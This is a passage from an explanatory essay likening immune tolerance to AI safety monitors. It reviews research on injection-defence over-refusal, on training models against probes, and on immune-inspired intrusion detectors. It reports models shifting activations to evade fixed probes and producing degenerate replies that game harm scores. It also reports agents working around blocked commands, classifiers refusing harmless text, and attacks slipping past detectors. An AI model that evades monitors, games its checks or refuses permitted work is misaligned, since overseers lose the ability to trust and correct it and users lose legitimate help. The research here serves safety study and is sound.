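A monitor that updates on its own labels can spread its errors in a comparable way, because it trains on its false alarms as examples of harm and then starts to flag similar cases. The cause is different, since tissue damage exposes new material, while a monitor already has access to every case. The resemblance is closer when alarms change what an agent does. If a monitor blocks a harmless command, the agent may try a workaround, as Claude models sometimes did in the cases Anthropic reported in October 2026. The workaround may look more suspicious than the original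 command and raise another alarm.

An infection can also start an autoimmune attack through molecular mimicry, when receptors that bind part of a microbe also bind a similar part of the body. In rheumatic fever, an immune response to streptococcus bacteria damages the heart. Safety training can similarly lead an AI model to mistake harmless text for an attack because it contains words that attackers use. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested models trained to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that attackers hide in the text an AI system reads. After training with a method called StruQ, the model refused 70 to 71% of harmless texts containing trigger words, such as a programming tool's guide that explained how to "ignore" differences in spacing. After training with another method, SecAlign, a model refused 3 to 7% of general texts with such words, but 45 to 65% of those about security.

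Those defences change the model itself, and the test had only 61 harmless texts. But separate monitors can make the same mistake. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gave several safety classifiers harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. One of them, Granite, flagged 2 of 113 prompts with a single trigger word and 12 of 113 with three. Two others flagged none, so the confusion is avoidable. The gambling experiment suggests that training on harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones is one way to avoid it.

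Doctors sometimes weaken immune tolerance on purpose. Cancer drugs called checkpoint inhibitors block molecules that restrain T cells, so the cells attack a tumour more strongly. Ipilimumab blocks CTLA-4, which regulatory T cells also use, and nivolumab blocks PD-1. The CheckMate 067 trial compared the two drugs, separately and together, in 945 patients with advanced melanoma. *Long-Term Outcomes With Nivolumab Plus Ipilimumab or Nivolumab Alone Versus Ipilimumab* reports median survival of 72.1 months with both drugs, 36.9 with nivolumab alone and 19.9 with ipilimumab alone. The stronger attack also harmed patients more. Toxic effects led 38.3% of those on both drugs to stop treatment, according to *Delayed and Concurrent Stereotactic Radiosurgery in Immunotherapy-Naïve Melanoma Brain Metastases*.

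A second trial, CheckMate-915, gave the drugs to 1,883 patients after surgeons had removed their tumours. *Adjuvant Approaches in Fully Resected Stage III and IV Cutaneous Melanoma* reports severe side effects in 32.6% of patients on both drugs and 12.8% of those on nivolumab alone. After two years, 64.6% of the first group and 63.2% of the second were free of relapse, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The trials used different doses, so they are only loosely comparable, but the second drug may have helped less here because many patients had little or no cancer left to attack. Lowering a monitor's threshold involves a similar trade-off. When harm is rare, it adds about as many false alarms as when harm is common, but it catches less additional harm.

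A developer can restore the monitor's old threshold in seconds, whereas an autoimmune disease set off by a checkpoint inhibitor can continue after the treatment stops. But restoring the threshold no longer fixes the problem if the developer has already retrained the monitor on the extra false alarms.

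## What happens when a model is trained on its monitor's score?

A developer can also use a monitor's scores to train the model being monitored, by penalising activations that look harmful. This is appealing because a probe may detect something the model's replies don't show, such as a lie. But training on the scores changes the activations that the monitor measures. Ordinary fine-tuning makes a probe outdated as a side effect, and in Shire and Kim's experiments it moved activations almost at right angles to the probe's direction. Training on the score pushes activations along that direction, because this lowers the penalty fastest.

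The linear probe from the first worked example has weights w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and scored a case at 1.5 against a threshold of 1. Moving the activation by a small step s changes the score by w·s. For a step of a given length, the score falls most when s points directly away from w. The length of w is 1.87, so a step of length 0.27 in that direction brings the score below the threshold. The model may be able to shift its activation that far without changing its reply.

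### Fixed and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, tested whether updating the probe during training changes the outcome. To study harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. Both models comply with most harmful requests. The researchers first fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies from BeaverTails, a public collection of labelled conversations.

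Training then took up to 50 steps. At each step, the model wrote replies to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scored every token of those replies at one layer. The researchers adjusted a LoRA adapter to reduce

average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL

where z is a token's score and a positive score means harmful. A token with z = 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the average, and a token at −1 or below contributes nothing. KL measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have moved from those of the original model, and β sets how much this counts. The KL term discourages changes that would make the model less useful.

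The researchers compared a fixed probe, a continuously updated probe and a retrained probe. The fixed probe never changed. For the continuously updated probe, they ran the 1,500 labelled replies through the current model after every step and trained the probe further from its existing weights. For the retrained probe, they discarded the weights each time and fitted new ones. They repeated everything with a group of 16 probes that read a non-linear transformation of the activations. The group flags a token if any one of its probes does.

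An AI judge rated the replies to 40 new harmful prompts from 0 (no harmful help) to 1. For each model, the table gives the average rating of the least harmful version that kept at least 95% of the model's original performance on knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

| Probe during training | Mistral, one probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one probe | Llama, 16 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
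| No training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Fixed | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Retrained | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Llama 3 8B with its normal refusal training scored 0.09. Updating the probe clearly mattered, but with 40 prompts it is hard to tell which of the two update methods worked better.

With fixed probes, the penalty fell to zero while the models still gave a good deal of harmful help. The activations for harmful and harmless text had both moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary but remained easy to tell apart. Suppose harmful tokens score 2 on average and harmless ones −2. A shift of −3 takes these averages to −1 and −5, and the typical harmful token no longer adds to the penalty. A refitted probe would put its boundary near −3 and flag the harmful tokens again. Shifting all the activations together therefore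 doesn't reduce the penalty for long when the probe is continuously updated, which is probably why the models in that setting had to change what they wrote.

The models often replaced harmful answers with poor ones. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies in the selected versions trained with continuously updated probes. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other replies looked like instructions but contained nothing usable, and many, particularly from Mistral, broke down into repetition. Such replies earn low harm scores, so a fall from 0.73 to 0.01 overstates how much the model's behavior improved. The penalty discourages certain activations but doesn't specify what a good reply would be.

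The results for honesty were more coherent. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes for dishonesty at 16 layers. They then tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one continuously updated linear probe per layer, to 70% with 16 non-linear probes per layer, and to 75% with 16 linear probes per layer. Before training, the model agreed to write an article arguing that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed and invented whistleblowers to support it. Afterwards, it told the user that the animal was real. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to pick the most honest version of each model. They also tested only continuously updated probes for honesty, so the results don't show whether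 fixed ones would have failed.

### Could a new probe still read the property?

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the selected models and tested them on held-out texts. For harmfulness, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 after training with continuously updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before. For honesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. New probes also worked on the models trained against fixed probes, so those models still contained the information that the old probe could no longer detect.

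These tests mostly used stored texts by other writers or models. They show that the trained model still represents harmful and harmless text differently when reading it, but not quite that a probe would catch the harmful replies the model still writes. The new probes were also much weaker on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.72. Training was not the main reason, since a probe on the original model reached only 0.73.

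A newly fitted probe may also raise false alarms on a model that has improved. In a harmless dessert recipe, one such probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". A monitor that uses the highest token score could flag this reply, even though the average score was low.

The improvement in behaviour was easy to undo. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Llama on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. The harm score of the version trained against 16 continuously updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the version with normal refusal training rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. A developer who trained a model against probes in this way would need to check both the model and the monitor again after the next routine update.

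### Where the labels came from

Every refit in this study used the same labelled texts. The activations changed as the model changed, but a reply that explained how to steal a car was always labelled "harmful". Each refit therefore used correct labels to train the probe to recognise harmful text from the model's current activations.

A self-labelled update would lack this correct information. In the example with the shift of −3, the old probe scores most harmful tokens below zero, so it would label them harmless. Training on the score would then produce false tolerance much faster than ordinary drift would, because the model moves in the direction that makes the labels wrong. The success of continuous updating in this study is therefore not evidence that a monitor can safely learn from its own verdicts while a model trains on its score.

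Fixed examples can still become outdated as the model's replies change. Over 50 steps this may not matter much, but over months of training a developer would probably need people to label some of the new replies.

### Two ways of using the score

The effect also depends on how the score is used in training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared two methods on Gemma-3-1B, a small model that had not yet been safety-trained. The researchers asked the model to respond to toxic online comments and used a separate text classifier to check its replies for toxicity.

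The first method was direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model to make one reply more likely and another less likely. The original model generated five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. Wehner and Fritz treated the reply with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. For comparison, they also chose pairs with the text classifier. The second method was ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, with a fixed probe's toxicity probability added to the loss as a penalty.

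Wehner and Fritz used two kinds of probe to test whether toxicity was still detectable. They trained held-out probes on the original model and did not use them in the model's training. They fitted new probes after that training had finished.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
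| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Before training, 22 to 23% of replies were toxic. DPO with probes cut this by more than a third, and the probe that chose the pairs still had an AUC of 0.98. The penalty only slightly reduced the increase in toxicity, and the AUC of the probe it used fell to 0.94, compared with 0.97 without a penalty. Wehner and Fritz think the training mostly lowered all the scores together, so that a lower threshold would restore much of the lost accuracy. The fixed probes in the Zurich and Tübingen study failed in much the same way.

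Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserves the signal because the model has to keep telling preferred replies from rejected ones. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. In DPO, the probe's scores were used only to label the replies before training began, so later changes in the model's activations could not change those labels. Under the penalty, the probe scored the current activations at every step, so the model could lower the loss by changing them.

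Neither explanation makes it obvious why choosing pairs with a text classifier damaged the probes most. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy. The AUC figures may also be unreliable because so few toxic replies were left. The finding that new probes usually work well after training agrees with the later study, but the ranking of methods needs more evidence.

### When repeated retraining settles down

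If a model changes in response to its monitor and the developer then retrains the monitor, the two may eventually stabilize or keep changing. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out when this kind of process stabilizes. It calls a prediction performative if the prediction changes the outcome it predicts, as in the earlier hospital simulation, where a predicted death could lead doctors to withhold treatment.

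Let θ be the detector's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that appears while that detector is in use. Retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on this data,

θ_next = the value of θ′ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on a single case z, and E is the average over cases. A detector is stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same detector. Whether retraining reaches a stable detector depends on three constants.

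| Constant | What it measures |
|---|---|
| ε (sensitivity) | How far the data can move when θ changes by one unit |
| β (smoothness) | How much the slope of the loss can change when θ or the data changes by one unit |
| γ (strong convexity) | The least curvature the loss has anywhere, as a function of θ |

The distance between two distributions is the average distance one would have to move the data to turn one into the other. If two detectors differ by some amount, then after one round of retraining they differ by at most εβ/γ times that amount. When

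εβ/γ < 1, or equivalently ε < γ/β

the differences shrink every round, and retraining converges to a single stable detector from any starting point. The system's response to the detector has to be weak compared with the curvature of the loss.

Suppose an anomaly detector's baseline θ is the average number of records an agent reads per task, and its loss is ½(z − θ)², where z is the number read in a given task. The slope of this loss is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1 and the condition is ε < 1. Suppose also that training penalises the agent for exceeding the baseline, so it reads more when the baseline is higher. With baseline θ it reads 10 + εθ records on average, and retraining the detector makes this the new baseline.

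| Retrainings | Baseline, ε = 0.5 | Baseline, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 99.3 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 321.5 |

In the first case, each retraining halves the distance to the stable value, which is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. In the second case, the distance grows by a fifth each time and the baseline never settles. A rolling average with a small update fraction would only slow this growth, but adding fixed data stops it. If half the training data always comes from old tasks that average 10 records, the next baseline is 10 + 0.6θ, which settles at 25. The agent then reads 40 records per task, which is far enough above the baseline that the detector may still raise an alarm.

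A detector can be stable without being safe. In the first case, the agent ends up reading twice as many records as the initial baseline allowed, and the detector accepts this as normal. A stable detector also may not be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast that influences a coin flip. In one version, the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + θ and the true probability is 0.6 + 0.2θ. Retraining settles at θ = 0.125, where both are 62.5%. But the average squared error between forecast and outcome is lowest at θ = 0.167, where the forecast is 66.7% and the true probability is 63.3%. The error is lower there because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which outweighs the gap between the two probabilities.

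### What later work adds

The condition guarantees convergence. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining can fail when any one of the assumptions doesn't hold, but it doesn't always fail. In their simplest example, the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the detector's value reaches one half, so a detector retrained on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A monitor that blocks actions scoring above a threshold could cause a similar jump if an agent changes its approach as soon as the monitor blocks one.

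*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that choosing among detectors at random avoids the problem. The developer trains each version on all the data so far, or uses another method whose average loss approaches that of the best single detector in hindsight. For each new case, the developer picks one of the past versions at random. This mixture is stable, meaning that no single detector would have done better, on average, on the data the mixture produced. The proof makes no assumption about how the system responds, and it extends to data that depend on every detector the developer has used. Finding a single stable detector can be much harder. The paper cites a 2026 proof that this is PPAD-hard when εβ/γ exceeds 1, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

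But the mixture can be inaccurate. In the alternating example, training on all past outcomes brings the detector's value close to one half, while every outcome is 0 or 1. The squared error is therefore about a quarter, the same as if the detector always predicted one half for a fair coin.

Another extension, *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), drops the requirement for the loss to be convex in the model's parameters, which neural networks don't meet, but it requires a stronger assumption about sensitivity.

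### Checking the condition for a language model

Measuring ε for a language model would require training the model against two slightly different probes and comparing the resulting activations. The limit has to hold for every pair of probes, so a few experiments can show that ε is large but not that it is small.

The distance between two probes is also hard to interpret, because probes can point in very different directions and still detect nearly the same thing. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes on different samples of the same data, with no change in the model, and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, or an angle of about 75 degrees. In the Zurich and Tübingen study, updated probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. This suggests that the model responded strongly, but rotation alone may overstate how much the model changed.

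The loss functions are also a problem. Farina and Perdomo point out that the usual loss for logistic regression, the most common way to fit a probe, isn't strongly convex on every case, so γ is zero unless the developer adds a penalty on large weights. The Zurich and Tübingen study fitted its probes with a hinge loss, which is two straight lines joined at a corner. The lines have no curvature, and the slope jumps at the corner, so β has no finite value.

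The original theory also requires D to stay fixed, so that the same detector always produces the same data. A model in training violates this requirement because its weight changes carry over from one step to the next. With the fixed probes, for example, the activations kept moving even though the detector did not change. Farina and Perdomo's result for history-dependent data is closer to this situation, but it guarantees only that the mixture of detectors is stable, not that the model behaves well. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying what makes retraining unstable than for predicting whether a particular monitor will settle.

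### Should developers train on interpretability signals?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that penalising the bad thoughts a detector can read partly rewards bad thoughts that are harder to read. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In March 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this practice "the most forbidden technique". He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and use the tools that examine its reasoning only to detect misbehaviour. If developers train on such a tool, the model may learn to hide misbehaviour from it rather than stop misbehaving.

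*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, which quotes both arguments, agrees with them for today's language models unless interpretability tools become reliable enough to catch every harmful thought. It makes an exception for a design, loosely based on the brain, that keeps beliefs and desires in separate parts. The detector would read the beliefs, but its signal would change only the desires, so training would not directly push the beliefs into a form the detector can't read. A later note in the same post acknowledges that if the system happened to find a deceptive plan that didn't trigger the detector, the reward would still make it more likely to repeat that plan.

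Supporters of this kind of training think developers badly need it. The interpretability company Goodfire wants to shape what a model learns from each training example, an approach it calls intentional design. Judging models only by their output is also risky, because a capable model could learn to give answers that look good without adopting the intended behaviour. All training relies on imperfect measures of what developers want, and it isn't obvious that a probe must be a worse target than people's ratings of replies. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* criticises Goodfire's plan on the grounds that training pressure eventually degrades any technique developers apply it to.

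In experiments so far, fixed probes' scores improved while most of the harmful behaviour remained, as critics had predicted. But training did not remove the signal itself, which was the stronger prediction. New probes lost at most 0.03 of AUC on the main tests, even under continuous updating, which might be expected to do the most damage because it penalises the model for every new direction in which a probe finds harm. Some later layers did become harder to read when the researchers retrained the probe from scratch at every step.

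That evidence comes from small adapters, at most 50 training steps and models with up to 14 billion parameters, and it leaves open what stronger training would do. It also relies on one linear probe to check another, fitted to the same kind of data. The critics mainly worry about a capable model that hides something its developers have no labelled examples of, and none of these experiments tested that.

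## How did detectors built on immune principles perform?

Since the 1990s, computer scientists have built intrusion detectors that copy mechanisms of the immune system. The detectors described here watched files, networks and ordinary programs rather than AI models, but most of them also had to tell attacks from harmless changes. They caught nearly all the attacks in their tests, often with few false alarms. They had more difficulty deciding when to accept new behaviour, and one system's rule for doing so would have let an attack through.

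### Negative selection

In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) based an algorithm called negative selection on the way the thymus screens T cells. The algorithm detects changes to a file, such as those a virus makes.

For example, the algorithm cuts the 16-bit file 1011011100110000 into four strings, 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. It counts two strings as a match if they agree in at least two neighbouring positions. It then generates random four-bit strings and deletes any that match part of the file. The strings 1000 and 1100 both match 0000, so the algorithm deletes them. It keeps 1101, which matches none of the four, as a detector, and regularly compares the file with it. If a virus changes 0011 to 0001, the last two positions match the detector, and the algorithm reports a change.

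In this example, 1101 is the only possible detector, because each of the other 15 strings matches some part of the file. It detects eight of the 12 strings that don't belong in the file. A virus could write the other four (0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010) into the file unnoticed, because any detector that matched them would also match the file. Researchers call such strings holes.

Finding detectors gets harder as the file grows. As in the earlier model of T cells, a random string survives the screening with probability (1 − m)^N, where m is the chance that two random strings match and N is the number of strings in the file. To end up with R detectors, the algorithm has to generate about

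R / (1 − m)^N

random strings. Forrest and colleagues tested this with 32-bit strings that matched if they agreed in eight neighbouring positions, which makes m about 0.05. In theory, 46 detectors should then catch about 91% of changes to a single string. The last row of the table comes from the formula and the others from their experiments.

| Strings in the file | Random strings needed to find 46 detectors |
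|---|---|
| 8 | 69 |
| 32 | 240 |
| 64 | 1,253 |
| 128 | 34,915 |
| 256 | about 24 million |

With 128 strings, the detectors caught 84% of changes. A stricter matching rule slows how fast the required work grows, and the best value of m is again about 1/N. The algorithm also detected a real virus that had altered a program of 655 strings. With a rule requiring nine matching positions, ten detectors caught the virus in every trial, and finding those detectors took about 7,300 random strings. But the virus added 300 bytes to the program, a much larger change than altering one string.

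Negative selection in this form suits data that rarely changes. A legitimate edit to the file would also set off an alarm, and someone would then have to generate new detectors.

### LISYS and its short-lived detectors

LISYS, a later system from the University of New Mexico, continually replaced its detectors. It monitored a network of 50 computers and encoded each connection as a 49-bit string that recorded the two computers and the service they used. Hofmeyr and Forrest's *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System* describes a detector's life cycle.

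Each computer holds 100 detectors, which begin as random strings. The system deletes any detector that matches a connection in its first four days. A detector that survives can raise an alarm, but only after about ten matches close together in time. A person then has a day to confirm that the alarm was correct. If nobody confirms it, the system deletes the detector. Confirmation, which corresponds to the T cell's second signal, allows the detector to become a memory detector. Memory detectors have no fixed lifespan and raise an alarm after a single match. Other detectors last about 14 days on average, and new random ones replace them. Because the new detectors have to survive four days of current traffic, the system gradually adapts to new behaviour.

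In *Immunity by Design*, Hofmeyr and Forrest tested LISYS on real network traffic, using 43 days for training and the next seven to count false alarms. Without the ten-match threshold or human confirmation, LISYS raised 74 false alarms a day. The threshold cut this to eight, and confirmation cut it to four. LISYS also detected all eight attacks in the test, seven recorded on the real network and one simulated.

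In the *Architecture* experiments, LISYS did better still. It detected all seven real attacks and raised 1.76 false alarms a day, in about 25,000 connections. But Hofmeyr and Forrest generated the normal traffic by drawing at random from a fixed list of past connections, so normal behaviour never changed and the results don't show how well LISYS adapts. In both studies, the researchers also left out ordinary traffic to web and file servers, because those servers constantly communicate with new computers and have no stable pattern. Monitoring an AI agent that browses the web would present the same problem.

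In the simulations, shortening the screening period from four days to half a day raised false alarms from about 1.7 to 15 a day. Memory helped LISYS detect repeated attacks. It detected 25% of 1,000 artificial connections when they first appeared and 75% when they appeared again 20 days later.

LISYS can wrongly tolerate attacks in several ways. If a harmful connection is common enough, screening removes every new detector that matches it. An attacker can also stay below the ten-match threshold by making few connections. And if the person who should confirm an alarm is away for a day, LISYS destroys the detector that caught the attack.

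Hofmeyr and Forrest treated an alarm as false unless a person confirmed it, partly because an attacker could forge reports of false alarms and teach the system to ignore an attack. Confirming real attacks also takes less work than reporting false alarms, which are more common. However, the system's memory then depends on prompt review, which the earlier hospital studies suggest is hard to maintain.

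Long-lived memory detectors can raise more false alarms over time, because behaviour that was once a sign of attack may later become normal. Aickelin and Cayzer (2002) warn of this problem in *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems*. LISYS removes a memory detector when nobody confirms its alarm. Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley designed a related algorithm, dynamic clonal selection, for data in which normal behaviour changes. They later extended it to delete memory detectors that had begun to react to normal behaviour.

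### pH and its rules for accepting change

Somayaji and Forrest's *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (2000) describes pH, short for "process homeostasis", which records what each program on a computer normally does instead of generating random detectors. It monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file.

For each call, pH notes which calls came shortly before it and how many steps earlier. If a program makes the calls open, read and close, the record for "close" will include "read, one step before" and "open, two steps before". A call is abnormal if any of these pairs is missing from the program's record of normal behaviour. pH then slows the program down. In the version that Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, tested most thoroughly, the delay before each call is

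0.01 × 2^n seconds

where n is the number of abnormal calls among the program's last 128. One abnormal call causes a delay of 0.02 seconds, ten cause about 10 seconds, and 20 cause nearly three hours. A harmless oddity therefore costs the user little, while a burst of strange behaviour almost stops the program.

pH keeps two records for each program. The training record takes in every new pair, even while an attack is under way. The testing record, which pH uses to judge behaviour, changes only when pH replaces or discards it as a whole. Three rules connect them.

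| What happens | What pH does |
|---|---|
| The program settles down and produces no new pairs for a further week | Copies the training record over the testing record |
| More than 12 of the last 128 calls are abnormal | Erases the training record and keeps the testing record |
| The program has made more than 30 abnormal calls in total | Discards the testing record and stops responding until the program settles down again |

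A program has settled down when it has made more than four times as many calls as it had when the last new pair appeared. If that pair came at call 6,000, the program has to make more than 24,000 calls before the week's wait begins.

The wait was added because the 2000 version often accepted a record too early. Programs that made many calls in a few minutes seemed stable before they had shown their full range of behaviour. When this happened to the program that controls the screen, pH could freeze the user's whole session. The 2000 version also had a riskier rule for accumulated anomalies: once a program passed the limit, pH immediately began using a copy of the training record, so whatever had caused the anomalies became normal. Somayaji and Forrest acknowledged a continuing risk that pH could learn to accept intrusions.

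Somayaji ran the later version on four computers in everyday use. A manual correction means someone had to tell pH to stop delaying a harmless program.

| Computer | Days on which pH could respond | Programs with an accepted record | Abnormal calls per day | Manual corrections per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somayaji's home computer | 20 | 30% | 53 | 2.45 |
| Another personal workstation | 18 | 26% | 31 | 0.45 |
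| University mail and web server | 66 | 13% | 22 | 0.61 |
| School web server | 75 | 29% | 6 | 0.20 |

One correction every five days on the school server is a good result. But at least 70% of the programs on each computer had no accepted record at the end of the test, so pH could not detect anomalies in them. Small programs that did the same job every night became stable quickly, while the text editor Emacs and the web browser Mozilla never did. A general-purpose AI agent would probably behave more like Emacs than like these small programs.

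In December 2001, Somayaji installed a new version of the C library, a collection of code that nearly all the programs on the computer shared. The update changed their behaviour together, so almost every program seemed abnormal, and Somayaji had to make pH discard all its accepted records. Fine-tuning can similarly make many probes out of date. Small security fixes usually caused no anomalies.

### The attack that pH would have accepted

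Somayaji lists nine attacks, some run against pH and some replayed from earlier recordings. pH detected all nine and could have stopped eight. Delays weren't enough to stop several of them, so pH also had to suspend a program for two days if it tried to start another program after a single abnormal call. This strict setting requires someone to be available to release harmless programs. Somayaji used it on the home computer for two weeks and made about 1.6 corrections a day, although only 80 of 1,467 programs had an accepted record.

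The exception was an attack on lpr, a printing program that reused its temporary file names after 1,000 jobs. The attacker links one of those names to a file they want to overwrite, then runs 999 useless print commands until the name comes up again. The next print job overwrites the file.

The first command produced four abnormal calls, each of the 999 useless ones produced two, and the last produced seven. No command reached the 12 that would have made pH erase its training record. But the total would have passed the limit of 30 on the 15th command. pH would then have stopped responding to lpr, and the attack could have continued at full speed. Raising the limit to 2,500 would have kept the delays in place, but they would have held up the attack for less than an hour.

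A sudden harmless change causes the opposite problem. If someone starts using a familiar program in a new way and it makes 20 abnormal calls close together, pH erases what it has just learned, resets its anomaly count and keeps the old testing record. The same thing happens the next time, so pH keeps delaying the program until a person steps in.

pH thus treats speed as a sign of harm, much as the immune system does in the discontinuity theory. It is a reasonable guess, because many attacks do cause a burst of strange calls. But the two rules made opposite mistakes, accepting a slow attack and repeatedly rejecting a fast but harmless change. Adjusting the limits would reduce one mistake at the cost of the other.

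### The case against negative selection

Negative selection had early success but then ran into difficulties with scale and excessive false alarms, according to *The DCA* (Greensmith, Feyereisl and Aickelin, 2010). In 2005, Thomas Stibor and colleagues argued that it scales badly and does no better than ordinary one-class methods, which also learn from normal data alone.

The file experiment shows why the objection is serious. Forrest and colleagues needed about 35,000 random strings to protect a file of 128 strings, and their detectors still missed 16% of changes. A program that simply stored the 128 original strings would have detected every string that didn't belong. A longer file would need a longer list, but the resources required wouldn't grow exponentially.

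Forrest and colleagues had already offered a partial defence. Generating the detectors takes the most computation, but it happens only once, and the number needed to catch a random change doesn't depend on the size of the file. Computers can also share the work of detection. If the same change reaches 100 computers that each hold a single, different detector, at least one will detect it at least 98% of the time. Someone who learns to evade one computer's detector would still have to evade the others. This defence works best for data that stays the same, because a changing baseline repeatedly requires new detectors.

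pH avoided the cost by storing normal behaviour directly. Its monitoring slowed a large software build by less than 5%, and users noticed no difference. The choice also affects which errors a detector makes, as Aickelin and Cayzer point out. Gaps in a set of negative detectors let intrusions through, whereas gaps in a record of normal behaviour cause false alarms. A developer who stores normal behaviour therefore has to keep adding to the record, which gives an attacker the chance to add to it too.

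### Looking for damage instead of strangeness

Other researchers thought the detectors had problems because they copied an outdated model of the immune system. Aickelin and Cayzer proposed basing detectors on Matzinger's danger theory, in which tissue damage triggers the immune response. Immunologists had been slow to accept the theory because it had little experimental support, according to Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin (2010), in *Artificial Immune Systems*. Aickelin and Cayzer, however, were interested only in whether it could produce better software.

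Signs of danger in a computer might include program crashes, unusual memory use or unexpected file changes. When such a sign appears, the system activates detectors that match events close to it in time. Suppose files start disappearing while a backup is running. Detectors for the backup and for the program deleting the files may both respond. The next night, the backup runs and nothing disappears, so the system deletes the detector for the backup. The system could therefore learn which events go with damage without a complete description of normal behaviour.

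Aickelin and Cayzer's paper contains no experiments and doesn't settle which signals to use. Some of its suggestions bring back the earlier problem, because a monitor can detect unusual memory use only if it has a baseline for memory use. Some damage is also intentional, as when a user deletes old files. And an AI agent can do harm without any sign of damage on its own computer, as with the false police tip in Philadelphia, which caused no crashes or deletions.

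The dendritic cell algorithm (DCA) put the theory into practice. In the body, dendritic cells collect protein fragments along with chemical signals from dying cells, then present the fragments to T cells. The T cells attack whatever carries the fragment if the signals indicate damage, and learn to tolerate it if they indicate normal cell death. The algorithm simulates many dendritic cells, each of which collects system calls from running programs along with measurements such as network traffic. It then combines the cells' classifications into a score for each program.

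Greensmith, Feyereisl and Aickelin tested the dendritic cell algorithm on port scans, in which an attacker probes other computers for services to exploit. They compared it with a self-organising map, a standard neural network that groups similar cases. The two methods did about equally well and raised false alarms on the same programs.

This result supports the researchers' claim that the DCA meets the standard of an established method, but it gives a developer little reason to choose the more complicated algorithm. The shared false alarms suggest that the measurements mattered more than the method of combining them. The comparison also covered only one kind of scan and didn't test how either method performs as normal behaviour changes over months.

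### Where the comparison with the body breaks down

Immune systems differ somewhat from person to person, including in their MHC molecules, which display peptides to T cells. Hofmeyr and Forrest give the example of the Epstein–Barr virus, whose main peptides can't bind to certain types of MHC. People with those types are more vulnerable to the virus, while others are protected. A software company usually installs the same monitor everywhere, so every copy has the same gaps.

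LISYS imitated the body's variety by rearranging the bits of each connection differently on each computer, so each computer had different holes. This improved detection of attacks that resembled normal traffic by up to a factor of three. However, a set of varied monitors is harder to test than a single one.

Copying also helps developers, who can give every agent an improved monitor on the same day, whereas one person's immune memory doesn't normally pass to other people. But an attacker who obtains a copy of the monitor can practise against it in private. Somayaji worked out how someone could hide a secret entrance in su, a program for switching between user accounts. If pH had compared only neighbouring calls, inserting three ordinary calls before the suspicious call would have made the sequence look normal. Hiding it from the real pH, which looks back eight calls, would be harder. Pathogens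 also evolve to escape detection, but they can't study an immune system before they infect someone.

A developer can also test a monitor without putting anything at risk. Hofmeyr and Forrest replayed recorded attacks and simulated months of traffic in a few hours. If an update goes wrong, the developer can restore the previous version. A body can't test a change to its tolerance in advance or undo it by restoring an earlier version. Random turnover of detectors, which helps clear outdated learning from LISYS, may therefore be unnecessary in a monitor whose developer can check each version against stored cases.

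LISYS and pH also depended on people for decisions that other cells make in the body. Someone had to confirm LISYS's correct alarms and release programs that pH had wrongly delayed. This help partly explains their low false-alarm figures, which therefore aren't evidence that an immune-inspired monitor can safely update itself without supervision.

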